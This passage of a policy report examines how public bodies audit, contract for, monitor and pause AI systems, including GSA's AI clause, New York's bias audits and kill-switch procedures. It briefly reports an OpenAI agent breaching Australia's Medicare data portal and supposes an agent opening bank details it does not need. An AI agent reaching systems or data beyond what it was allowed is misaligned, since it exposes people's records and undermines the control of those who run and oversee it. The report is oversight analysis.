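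ProPublica investigated the approval of Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government information. According to a former government reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors hired by Microsoft, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get the full picture. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on concerns that they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in official reports. This channel probably revealed problems that would have stayed hidden, but it also meant that the official reports, which agencies relied on, could be more favourable than the assessors' real views.

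Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully examine, and denies that its talks with FedRAMP were a back channel. Microsoft said it had always responded to requests and had provided comprehensive documentation. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, argued that auditors who meet professional standards have no inherent conflict of interest when the company they assess pays them. It said assessors should state concerns formally so that the company can fix the problem.

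Assessors can also have a continuing interest in keeping a client, because a critical report could cost them years of income from repeat assessments. ProPublica reported in an earlier article that Microsoft used Kratos for its annual reassessments as well as its initial authorisation.

FedRAMP's own reviewers did not depend on Microsoft's money, but they could not get the information either, so payment does not explain everything that went wrong. After 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, they still lacked diagrams of how the services encrypted data in transit. Microsoft's representative said that FedRAMP had never set a standard for such diagrams. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, but a new director restarted it the following year. The second team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

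An auditor in that position should decline to give an opinion. FedRAMP instead authorised the product in December 2024, with a warning about unknown risks, largely because several agencies already used it. The rules had allowed agencies to start using it before the review was finished. Even a fully independent assessor would have had trouble stopping a service that the Justice Department depended on.

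In 2025, Microsoft hired the Justice Department official who had approved its GCC High service for the department and later pressed FedRAMP to finish reviewing it. Microsoft said there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and her decisions, and ProPublica did not establish one. A compulsory waiting period before such moves would spare officials and companies the suspicion of such a connection.

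In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) treats the episode as a warning for AI purchases. FedRAMP now has about two dozen staff and its lowest budget in a decade, but is approving products at a record pace. Its parent agency says FedRAMP's role is to ensure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. That might work for a department with its own security specialists, but a small agency will often have to trust an assessor paid by the supplier.

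### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires independent audits of some hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies mostly to private employers. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier, but either of them can pay for the audit.

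For the main measure, the auditor divides the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.80. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination case. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks good candidates.

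For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely judge whether theirs do. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the rule-of-thumb limit that DWP also used. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply.

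Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and suppliers, and that there was wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law required an opinion but gave auditors no strong right to the evidence needed to form one.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

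The law produced some public figures where there had been none. But the same discretion would weaken a requirement to audit government AI, as US agencies have shown by reclassifying their high-impact AI. A better rule would specify which systems need an audit, require the agency and its supplier to provide the data, and state which results must lead to action.

### The independence of the US testing centre

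A public testing body has no clients to please, but it can depend on politicians. The US centre that agreed to help GSA evaluate AI models for federal agencies is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026 published by ABC News, cites two anonymous former officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

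The centre had no permanent director. One had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar story in October from the news website The Information, which said that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to two of the president's advisers. According to the story, the commerce secretary had invited those advisers six months earlier to help manage the centre. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed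 in August.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. Neither report gives an example of a changed finding, but agencies and the public can no longer read the centre's reports, so they would have trouble noticing if a finding were changed. Publishing results on a fixed schedule would answer much of the criticism, whichever office the staff report to.

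### Proposals for better auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, would have to observe a waiting period. They also call for tests of other ways to pay auditors. For government systems, suppliers could pay into a fund and the national audit office could choose the auditor.

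The proposal recommends accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from a larger market, but their argument that companies should not audit themselves does not depend on this.

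ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. The UK government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) sets out a plan to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need, as steps towards professional certification. This gradual approach is sensible while experts still disagree about how to test many systems, because an accreditation scheme introduced too early might mainly check that auditors had completed the right paperwork.

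FedRAMP's experience is a reason not to expect too much from accreditation. FedRAMP already approved its assessors, yet it put one of them, Kratos, on a corrective plan that could have led to Kratos losing its approval. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its staff more training. Microsoft's representative argued that a regulator that chooses the auditors should accept their answers. Accreditation is of little use unless someone regularly repeats part of the auditors' work and can reject their findings.

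### How often to repeat an audit

Audit conclusions go out of date for the same reasons as pre-launch checks, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this can happen within days or weeks. They propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails. In the benefits office, an audit opinion on version 4.2 would lapse if the supplier installed version 4.3, an employer changed its wage format or the office extended the model to a new benefit.

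A fixed annual audit, like New York's, is too slow on its own for software that changes every month. If a full audit takes three months and the supplier releases a new version each month, the auditor will always report on a version that is no longer in use. A full audit every month would cost too much. The proposal therefore uses occasional thorough assessments for things that change slowly, such as management, and continuous automated checks for the rest. It also adds reviews after major changes or serious incidents.

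The benefits office could test each new version of the model on 1,000 old claims whose right answers it already knows. If the new version changed 60 decisions, staff would need to examine only those 60, which might take a day or two. Once a year, the auditor would check that the office had done this for every version, and would repeat some of the tests. This works only if nobody can change the model unnoticed, which UWV could not guarantee.

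Rerunning old claims would not have caught the payroll fault, because they contain wages in the old format. The office would still need its random checks of new claims and an agreement that a CUSUM alarm suspends the audit opinion until someone finds the cause.

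## Contract rights to inspect, test, suspend and leave

An auditor can rerun version 4.2 of the benefits office's model only if that version still exists and the supplier grants access to it. Many suppliers run their models on their own computers and send customers only the results. If the benefits office's supplier does this, the office can monitor and stop the model only as far as its contract and technical access allow. If the contract does not mention logs, the supplier may not have kept any, and it can refuse to share those it has or charge for them.

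A legal right is not enough without the technical means to use it. The contract may entitle the office to a record of every file an agent opened, but the supplier can't provide that record if the software never made it. Staff who can download logs today may also lose that option in the next update if the contract does not protect it. The office has the most bargaining power before it signs, because once its clerks depend on the score, the supplier knows how hard it would be for the office to leave.

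### Eight rights and what they are for

| Right | What it lets the office do |
|---|---|
| Logs of each case, with the model's version | Measure errors, answer appeals and find people it must repay |
| Testing of the live system | Check the model that decides real claims, not a demonstration copy |
| Notice of changes | Test an update before it affects claimants |
| Access to the old version alongside the new one | Compare the two on the same claims, and go back if necessary |
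| Notice of incidents | Act on a leak or fault that the supplier discovers |
| Suspension without penalty | Stop the model without proving a breach or paying a termination fee |
| Data export | Keep its records and load them into another system |
| Help with exit | Keep the service running while it sets up a replacement |

The right to test should cover the live system, because a supplier's demonstration copy may have different instructions, filters or source documents. For example, New York's MyCity chatbot drew on the city's web pages, so a test of the underlying Microsoft service would not have shown how the chatbot answered business owners.

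Access to the old version saves a lot of checking. Suppose the supplier runs both versions for 30 days, the office puts 10,000 claims through each, and they disagree about 300. If one version refuses a claim and the other approves it, exactly one is right. Staff check a random 100 of the 300 and find that the new version is wrong 65 times. Across all 300, the new version therefore makes about 195 mistakes and the old version about 105, a difference of about 90 a month. Without the old version, the office would have to compare error rates from different months, and it takes about 391 checks to detect even a doubling from 2 to 4 percent. The comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, such as counting the same pay twice.

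### The US clause from March to October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote most of these rights into a standard clause for its AI contracts, 552.239-7001. It released a first draft in March 2026, soon after the government had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, called the draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what federal contractors must do when they use AI.

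The March text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) allowed an agency to run its own automated benchmarks on the production system at any time. The supplier had to provide the tools, and the agency did not have to reveal its test questions, so the supplier could not tune the model to pass them. Before replacing a model, the supplier had to use "reasonable effort" to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. The supplier had to report harmful changes within seven days of identifying them and security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. An agency could suspend the system until the supplier had fixed any performance problems.

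The draft also required suppliers to let agencies export their data in open formats, with enough of its structure for another system to rebuild the records. But it did not require suppliers to help agencies move to a replacement system. An agency and a supplier could agree to change the terms on data export and model updates for a particular order, but not the terms on testing and suspension.

In the March draft, GSA also sought a licence to use each system for "any lawful Government purpose", barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's own policies, and banned foreign AI. After strong objections from industry, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and released the final text at the end of September.

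| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Large language models (LLMs) that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | LLMs that the government buys, if they are a material feature and handle government data |
| Suspension | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
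| Responsibility for other companies' AI | The contractor answers for their compliance | The contractor must exercise due diligence over companies in four defined roles | The contractor must use best efforts to vet subcontractors |
| Supplier's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs up to a cap, after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | At most 25 percent of the value of the affected order |

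The final clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to its standing contracts with commercial suppliers in a November update.

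The new wording on suspension is the biggest gain for operational accountability because an agency can now stop using an LLM while it investigates, before it can prove that anything is wrong. Under the earlier drafts, a supplier could have argued that there was no performance problem or that it had already fixed it. However, the sentence on suspension does not mention payment. An agency that pays a fixed annual fee might still owe it while the model is off, so the agency should settle this in the order. Paying by use largely avoids the problem. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA's latest agreement with Anthropic offers agencies 40 percent off usage charges with no minimum purchase.

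The final text, quoted in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), keeps the other monitoring rights with qualifications. Agencies can still benchmark the live system, but the supplier now has to make only "best efforts" to provide the tools. The 30-day and 15-day periods for comparing versions remain, still subject to reasonable efforts. For systems that work in several steps, such as agents, the supplier must provide a summary of the recorded actions, the sources retrieved and any access by human reviewers. This duty covers only what the system performs and records. If a system cannot provide a required record when the agency signs the contract, the supplier can offer an interim arrangement and make best efforts to develop the feature.

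GSA also kept the seven-day notice of harmful changes, but the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change. Suppose a supplier updates a model on 1 March, realises on 20 March that the update has made it less accurate, and tells the office on 27 March. The office will have used the worse model for 26 days. If the update did as much damage as the payroll fault, the office would have wrongly refused about 400 more people. A supplier that never tests the model on benefit claims may not identify the change at all. To get warning before a change, an agency could ask for 30 days' notice of any planned material change. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* reports that the June draft required this.

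In June, GSA replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to maximise the use of LLMs from US companies. In the final clause, it removed the four supplier roles and most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", including a ban on embedding partisan judgements. Suppliers must instead use reasonable efforts to make an LLM accurate and objective and have it acknowledge uncertainty.

The March draft covered AI in general, whereas the final clause covers only LLMs. This change received less attention, but it matters more for people who depend on public services. The final clause covers the benefits office's chatbot, but it no longer covers the office's risk score unless the supplier built the score on an LLM. Agencies that buy conventional models to score claims, match faces or select people for investigation still have to negotiate these rights themselves.

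The final clause also requires the supplier, at the end of the contract, to permanently delete government data and custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy, but it could also destroy the only copy of a model used to refuse someone's claim. Nobody could then rerun the model if the claimant appealed six months later. The office should export its logs, check that it can read them and arrange for someone to keep the customised model before it lets the supplier delete anything.

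### Suppliers' objections and GSA's answers

Suppliers objected most strongly to being held responsible for models they did not make. A company that sells a case-management platform may use an LLM made by a second company and hosted by a third. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of government contractors, warned in its *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government less secure.

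The June draft tried to solve this by assigning duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, each with its own terms. Holland & Knight lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties would reach companies that might have no contract with the government. The software industry group BSA replied that service providers probably could not comply, and asked GSA to limit the clause mainly to LLM developers.

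Developers and platform companies each thought the draft put duties on the wrong party. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's objection that the publisher of an open model, which anyone can download, might never receive government data. Palantir called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider to standards for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the proposal.

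GSA accepted much of this. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia requested. The main contractor must vet subcontractors and must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

As the suppliers said, a platform company cannot stop a developer from retiring a model. But an agency that has no contract with the developer has even less influence. The platform company chose the model, and could have chosen one whose developer promises longer notice. When GSA relaxed the contractor's responsibility, it shifted more of the risk to the agency and the people it serves.

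Suppliers also worried about termination. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the March draft would have made them pay certain shutdown costs, with no cap and no chance to fix the problem first. In June GSA added a cap, written notice and a duty to tell the supplier the basis for its decision. These protections are reasonable because they apply to termination and its costs. It would be much worse for the public if an agency had to wait for the supplier's repairs before suspending a harmful model.

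Procurement lawyers at Venable criticised the June draft for not defining "processed by" or "incidental", which left suppliers unsure whether the clause applied to their products. The final clause replaces the exception for incidental uses with a test of whether the LLM is a material feature. It also expressly covers document and productivity tools, although BSA had wanted a broader exception for commercial products. Covering these tools makes sense for monitoring, because staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs used a general office assistant to write clinical notes.

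Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement law studies at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She had considered the requirement unworkable both technically and in a contract. The government can still test an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what this means. Her concern also applies to suspension. A power to suspend at any time lets an agency act quickly when it finds a high error rate, but it also lets an official stop a model for giving politically unwelcome answers. Agencies could reduce this risk by recording the reason for each suspension and publishing it afterwards.

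### The EU's model clauses

The EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI are voluntary. They grew out of standard terms that Amsterdam had written for buying algorithms, and a network supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. A public body that uses them attaches either the full version, for systems that count as high-risk under the AI Act, or a lighter version, for other systems. Unlike GSA's final clause, they are not limited to LLMs, so they would suit the benefits office's risk score.

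The full version requires the supplier to make a system that keeps logs and that people can oversee and interrupt. The supplier must cooperate with audits and correct the system if it stops meeting the agreed requirements. It must also help the public body explain to an individual how the system reached a particular result. The weaker counterpart in GSA's clause is a summary of recorded actions, which GSA describes as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The EU's term is more useful to someone appealing against a refusal, provided the supplier can identify what led to the score.

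GSA's clause is more specific than the EU clauses about changes to a model, and it sets fixed periods for comparing versions and reporting harm. The EU clauses leave payment, liability and most other commercial terms to the main contract. A Dutch city could therefore have the technical means to stop a system but still owe the full fee while it is off. A public buyer outside the US could take its audit and explanation terms from the EU clauses and its terms on successor models and suspension from GSA's.

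### What a contract cannot secure

A right to suspend is of little use to an office that cannot do the work another way. Suppose the benefits office pays $50,000 a month for its model, while the 36 clerks who could replace it would cost $200,000 a month. Even if the contract waives the fee during a suspension, the office has to find the clerks and another $150,000 a month. A supplier might agree to keep an earlier version ready at little cost, which would help after a bad update but would not have helped with the payroll fault, because the earlier version would have counted the same pay twice.

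Many public bodies also buy commercial products on the supplier's standard terms. GSA can insist that its clause overrides those terms, including the ones users accept by clicking a button, because it buys for the whole federal government. A town that wants 30 licences for an office assistant has no such power, and the supplier may reserve the right to change the product at any time. Even federal agencies do not always buy through GSA, and some companies warned during the consultation that they might look for government work elsewhere. Towns could negotiate together or use a national framework contract, but the contract would have to include monitoring rights.

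Even good contract terms with a direct supplier may not control what the model's developer does. If a developer retires a model that a contractor uses, GSA's clause requires the contractor to tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it, and to make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that used all five business days would have left its customers 54 days to test a replacement and switch to it. OpenAI planned to close its evaluation service on 30 November too, so an agency that kept its test questions there would also have had to move them.

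An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid this dependence. It can keep the same version for as long as it likes, rerun old cases and switch the model off without asking anyone. In July 2026, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, told the government that open models help customers avoid being locked in to one provider. Some of them would profit from wider use of such models, but the point is sound. However, the agency would need engineers to run and secure the model, and might only exchange dependence on a developer for dependence on the contractor that employs them.

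Finally, a contract binds only the companies that sign it. In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A 72-hour notice clause in the portal's contracts would have bound the companies that built or ran the portal, but not the developer of an outside agent. Those companies could have reported the breach only if they had noticed it. To learn of such an intrusion sooner, a government has to detect it in its own logs or pass a law that requires AI developers to report what their agents do to other people's systems.

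## How a running system is paused

A contract may let the benefits office suspend its model at any time, but the office still has to decide which part of the model's work to stop, who gives the order and who decides claims in the meantime. It has several options short of switching the model off. NIST's *Manage* covers bypassing, disengaging and deactivating AI, and applies all three to single components as well as whole systems. It is part of a playbook of voluntary advice that NIST plans to update after revising the underlying risk framework.

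### Six kinds of pause

| Kind of pause | What the office needs | Harm it stops | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold adverse decisions while favourable ones continue | A queue between the score and the decision letter, and clerks to work through it | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments, and a wait for people in the queue |
| Exclude a group or a local office | A data field that identifies the affected claims before scoring | Errors confined to that group or office | Errors with other causes |
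| Raise the threshold for refusal | A setting the office controls, and past results at other thresholds | Doubtful refusals near the threshold | Confident mistakes |
| Return to an earlier version | The old version, its settings and data it can still read | Faults that an update introduced | Faults in the data or in both versions |
| Run the system without using its output | A switch that hides the scores from staff | Harm from relying on the scores | Privacy breaches and running costs |
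| Switch it off | Control over access, data feeds and every copy | Everything the system would have done next | Past decisions, and the loss of any benefit from the system |

After the payroll change, the model refuses 2,440 claims a month, 640 of them wrongly. If the office holds adverse decisions, clerks decide those 2,440 claims and the 7,560 approvals go out as usual. The office can do this on the day of the alarm without knowing the cause, which makes it the best first step for most benefit systems. Holding decisions protects current recipients better than new applicants, because recipients keep their benefit while the office holds a decision to end it, but applicants have no income until a clerk reaches their claim.

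Once the office traces the fault to the payroll company, it can narrow the pause to claimants paid by that company. If there are 800 of them that month, clerks can decide their claims in 400 hours, compared with 1,220 hours for all the refusals.

Raising the threshold would do little in this case, because doubled pay pushes a claim's score far above it. A higher threshold would help if an update had raised everyone's score slightly, or if the threshold had been too low from the start, as it probably was in Amsterdam. But the office would also pay more invalid claims.

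In "shadow mode", a system runs but nobody uses its output. An office can compare the system's scores with its clerks' decisions to find out whether a repair has worked. Shadow mode is unsuitable when the processing itself causes the harm. If police have no legal authority to scan faces in a street, hiding the matches from officers does not make the scanning lawful, so they have to switch the system off.

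Agents are harder to stop cleanly because they may be halfway through a task. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". A risk-scoring system is in a safe state once no new scores reach the clerks. But if an agent has changed a claimant's address in the payments database and not yet in the letters database, stopping it then could send the next letter to the old address.

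The Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *Agentic AI addendum*, which Australia announced in June 2026, pairs "kill switches" with rollback to the last known safe state. Rollback requires a record of each completed step and a way to reverse it. Some steps, such as delivering a letter, can't be reversed, and the DTA tells agencies to provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions.

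### From the alarm to the stop

A pause begins with a trigger, which is a measurement or event that requires someone to act, such as the office's CUSUM total reaching its alarm level. The alarm is useless if it goes to a shared mailbox that nobody has to read.

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. The software did not use machine learning. According to the US markets regulator, the SEC, an internal system had sent 97 automated emails about the error to a group of staff before the markets opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts.

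The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) recommends that agencies define severity levels, the thresholds for each, and who receives an alert and how. The benefits office could send a text message to a duty officer, and to a deputy if the officer does not acknowledge it within two hours.

The duty officer then triages the alarm by having a second checker re-read the cases behind it, looking for a jump in the inputs, and asking how many people the fault affects and whether the office can undo the harm. Triage should take a day or two and does not have to identify the cause. Australia's Attorney-General's Department, in a statement copied on a tracker by ANU Cybernetics, says it may restrict, correct or pause its use of AI "while we complete a full assessment". The department is right to allow for action before the assessment is finished, but "may"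 leaves it free to keep a system running.

A named official then decides whether to pause the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the AI Act's requirement that the people who oversee a high-risk system have authority as well as competence. In the United States, OMB's memorandum requires an official to sign to accept the risk of a high-impact system. The same official should be able to stop the system, because otherwise they accept a risk they cannot end.

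The office can divide this authority to save time. The duty officer could hold refusals for up to five working days without approval, and the accountable official could order a longer or fuller pause. Each needs a deputy with the same powers. Neither should report to a manager whose savings target depends on the model. The supplier should advise but have no veto.

The technical stop has to reach every copy of the system. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth still held old, defective code. Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* quotes the regulator's finding that no written procedure required anyone to check. When the orders began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began running the defective code too, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist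 Proceedings* (2013). Returning to an earlier version can therefore spread a fault if nobody has tested the return.

After a stop, the benefits system's scores may remain in a local office's spreadsheet or in a fraud team's software that collects them every night. Medical device makers have a similar problem when they recall a product already in hundreds of hospitals. US recall rules provide for "effectiveness checks" to verify that customers received the notice and acted on it. An hour after the stop, the benefits office could put a test claim through each local office and check that no score appears.

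Clerks then take over the affected claims. They need written instructions, including for claims the model had scored but nobody had decided. Claimants in the queue need to know how long they may wait and how to ask for an urgent payment. The office should tell the public when the fault began, if it knows, so that people it refused earlier can come forward. People affected by a pause also need to know the reasons for it, its expected effects and the alternatives. The Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian agencies to give staff, partners and users this information when they retire an AI system for good.

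Finally, the office has to preserve evidence. NIST advises organisations to keep material for forensic, regulatory and legal review. This means copying the model version, its settings, the inputs and the logs before the supplier repairs anything, because the quickest repair is often to overwrite the faulty version. The office should not delay the stop to make the copy.

EU law makes an exception for some police searches that use biometric matching on recorded material. If the judge or other authority refuses to authorise such a search, the police must stop it immediately and delete the personal data linked to it, according to the European Commission page. They must still document the use in the police file. An inquiry could therefore establish that the search took place, but might not be able to tell whom the system matched.

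### When to stop automatically

US stock markets halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply. If the S&P 500 index falls by 7 percent in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading stops for the rest of the day. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., according to the summary on JD Supra. An automatic halt works well here because prices can collapse before a committee could meet, the index is an exact measure, and a 15-minute wait does most investors little harm.

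Exchanges found it harder to choose a trigger for individual shares. In 2010 and 2011, they paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. Moise (2023) reports that this rule halted shares in large companies too often, sometimes because of erroneous trades. From 2013 the exchanges introduced a replacement triggered by quoted prices instead of completed trades. A public body should expect to revise its first triggers too.

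The Digital Transformation Agency recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that an agency has defined in advance, and human judgement for the rest. An automatic stop makes sense when the signal is nearly certain, or when the harm is fast or irreversible and a false alarm costs little. The benefits office might divide its triggers like this, with deadlines that fit its own staffing:

| Event | Response | Reason |
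|---|---|---|
| An unapproved model version starts scoring claims | Automatic return to the approved version | The version number leaves no doubt |
| Recorded wages from one employer double overnight | Automatic hold on refusals for that employer's staff | The office can easily undo a hold |
| An agent tries to open bank details it does not need | Automatic suspension of the agent | Its next action may be irreversible |
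| The CUSUM total reaches 4 | The official decides within three working days | The errors may be due to chance |
| The error rate rises in one small group | The official and a statistician decide within two weeks | The sample is small |
| A tribunal finds the method unlawful | The official takes legal advice and decides within a week | Software cannot judge how far the ruling applies |

Fraudsters may try to trigger an automatic stop. If the office responded to strange wage data by paying every claim, they could send such data and then submit false claims. Holding refusals instead gives them less to gain, because a clerk still has to decide each held claim.

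OMB points out that sometimes the AI is itself the safety device. If it has to act at once to prevent harm, waiting for a person to approve the action would defeat its purpose. The agency using it must still decide how people will oversee it.

### How much harm happens before a stop

The number of extra wrongful decisions before a pause takes effect is roughly:

cases per week × added error rate × (weeks to detect + weeks to decide + weeks to stop)

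If an office makes 2,000 decisions a week and a fault raises its error rate by two percentage points, it makes 40 extra wrongful decisions a week. If it takes eight weeks to detect the fault, four to decide what to do and one to stop the system, it makes 520 extra wrongful decisions (2,000 × 0.02 × 13). If the three steps take two weeks, one week and no time, it makes 120.

The three delays cost very different amounts to shorten. The table is based on one such fault a year and a cost of about $5,600 a month per clerk, as in the benefits office. The hours of work are guesses.

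| Delay | What shortens it | Yearly cost | Wrongful decisions prevented | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, from eight weeks to two | Nine more staff, to check 200 cases a week instead of 50 | $600,000 | 240 | $2,500 |
| Decision, from four weeks to one | 100 hours to agree triggers, name an official and train a deputy | $4,000 | 120 | $33 |
| Technical stop, from one week to none | 250 hours to build and rehearse a switch | $10,000 | 40 | $250 |

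The decision is by far the cheapest step to speed up, because the office mainly has to settle in advance who will decide and on what evidence. Detection causes the longest delay, but the office does not need all nine extra checkers permanently if it increases its checks only when something looks wrong. Faster detection would have helped little in Robodebt, where officials continued despite the evidence they had in 2014.

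An office can also reduce the number of cases per week, the first number in the formula. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to introduce AI systems in phases, for instance by releasing a new version to only some users at first. If a new version scores 5 percent of claims, or 100 a week, the same fault produces two extra wrongful decisions a week. If the office checked all 100 each week, it would take about four weeks to reach the 391 cases it needs for a reliable test. The fault would have harmed about eight people by then, compared with 160 if the new version had scored every claim. Phasing would not have limited the payroll fault, which affected a version already in full use.

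The formula assumes that the fallback makes as few mistakes as the system did before the fault. If the fault has raised the error rate from 2 to 4 percent and overworked clerks get 3 percent of decisions wrong, the pause prevents 20 wrongful decisions a week instead of 40. The office should therefore also check a sample of the clerks' decisions during the pause.

### Who does the work during a pause

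A clerk who spends half an hour on each claim and 32 hours a week on casework can decide 64 claims a week. If the office with 2,000 decisions a week can free ten clerks from other work, they can decide 640 of them.

| Pause | Claims for clerks each week | Clerks needed | Backlog after four weeks with ten clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off or hide its scores | 2,000 | 31 | 5,440 |
| Hold refusals, at 22 percent of decisions | 440 | 7 | None |
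| Exclude a group that makes up a tenth of claims | 200 | 3 | None |

With the system off, the queue grows by 1,360 claims a week. Someone who applied at the end of the fourth week would wait about eight and a half more weeks if the same ten clerks had to clear the queue by hand. With a hold on refusals, the ten clerks have time to spare. An office that could not cope with a complete stop may still be able to protect the people most at risk by holding refusals.

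This capacity shrinks if nobody maintains it. Suppose an office starts with 30 clerks who can decide claims from the evidence, 15 percent of them leave each year, and it does not replace them. After four years it has about 16. If those who remain are out of practice and now need 45 minutes a claim, their combined capacity falls from 1,920 claims a week to about 680. This can happen without anyone deciding to give up the fallback, and the savings from the vacant posts will look like a success of the model. The office cannot quickly reverse the loss, because new clerks need months of training.

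A sensible minimum is enough trained clerks to hold all adverse decisions, which in this example means seven clerks instead of 31. The office's random checks also help preserve skills, because the checkers decide claims from the evidence without seeing the score. Rotating the clerks through that work would give more of them practice.

The office should rehearse the pause as well. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard requires Australian agencies to test their continuity plans for critical systems. NIST's references include Chaos Monkey, a program Netflix uses to shut down its own servers at random, so that its engineers build a service that survives the loss. Random shutdowns would be reckless in a benefits office, but one local office could work without the score for a planned day every few months. Staff would record how long the stop took, how many claims each clerk decided and whether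 the deputy could be reached by phone. They could also practise going back to the earlier version, the step that went wrong at Knight.

### Objections to pausing

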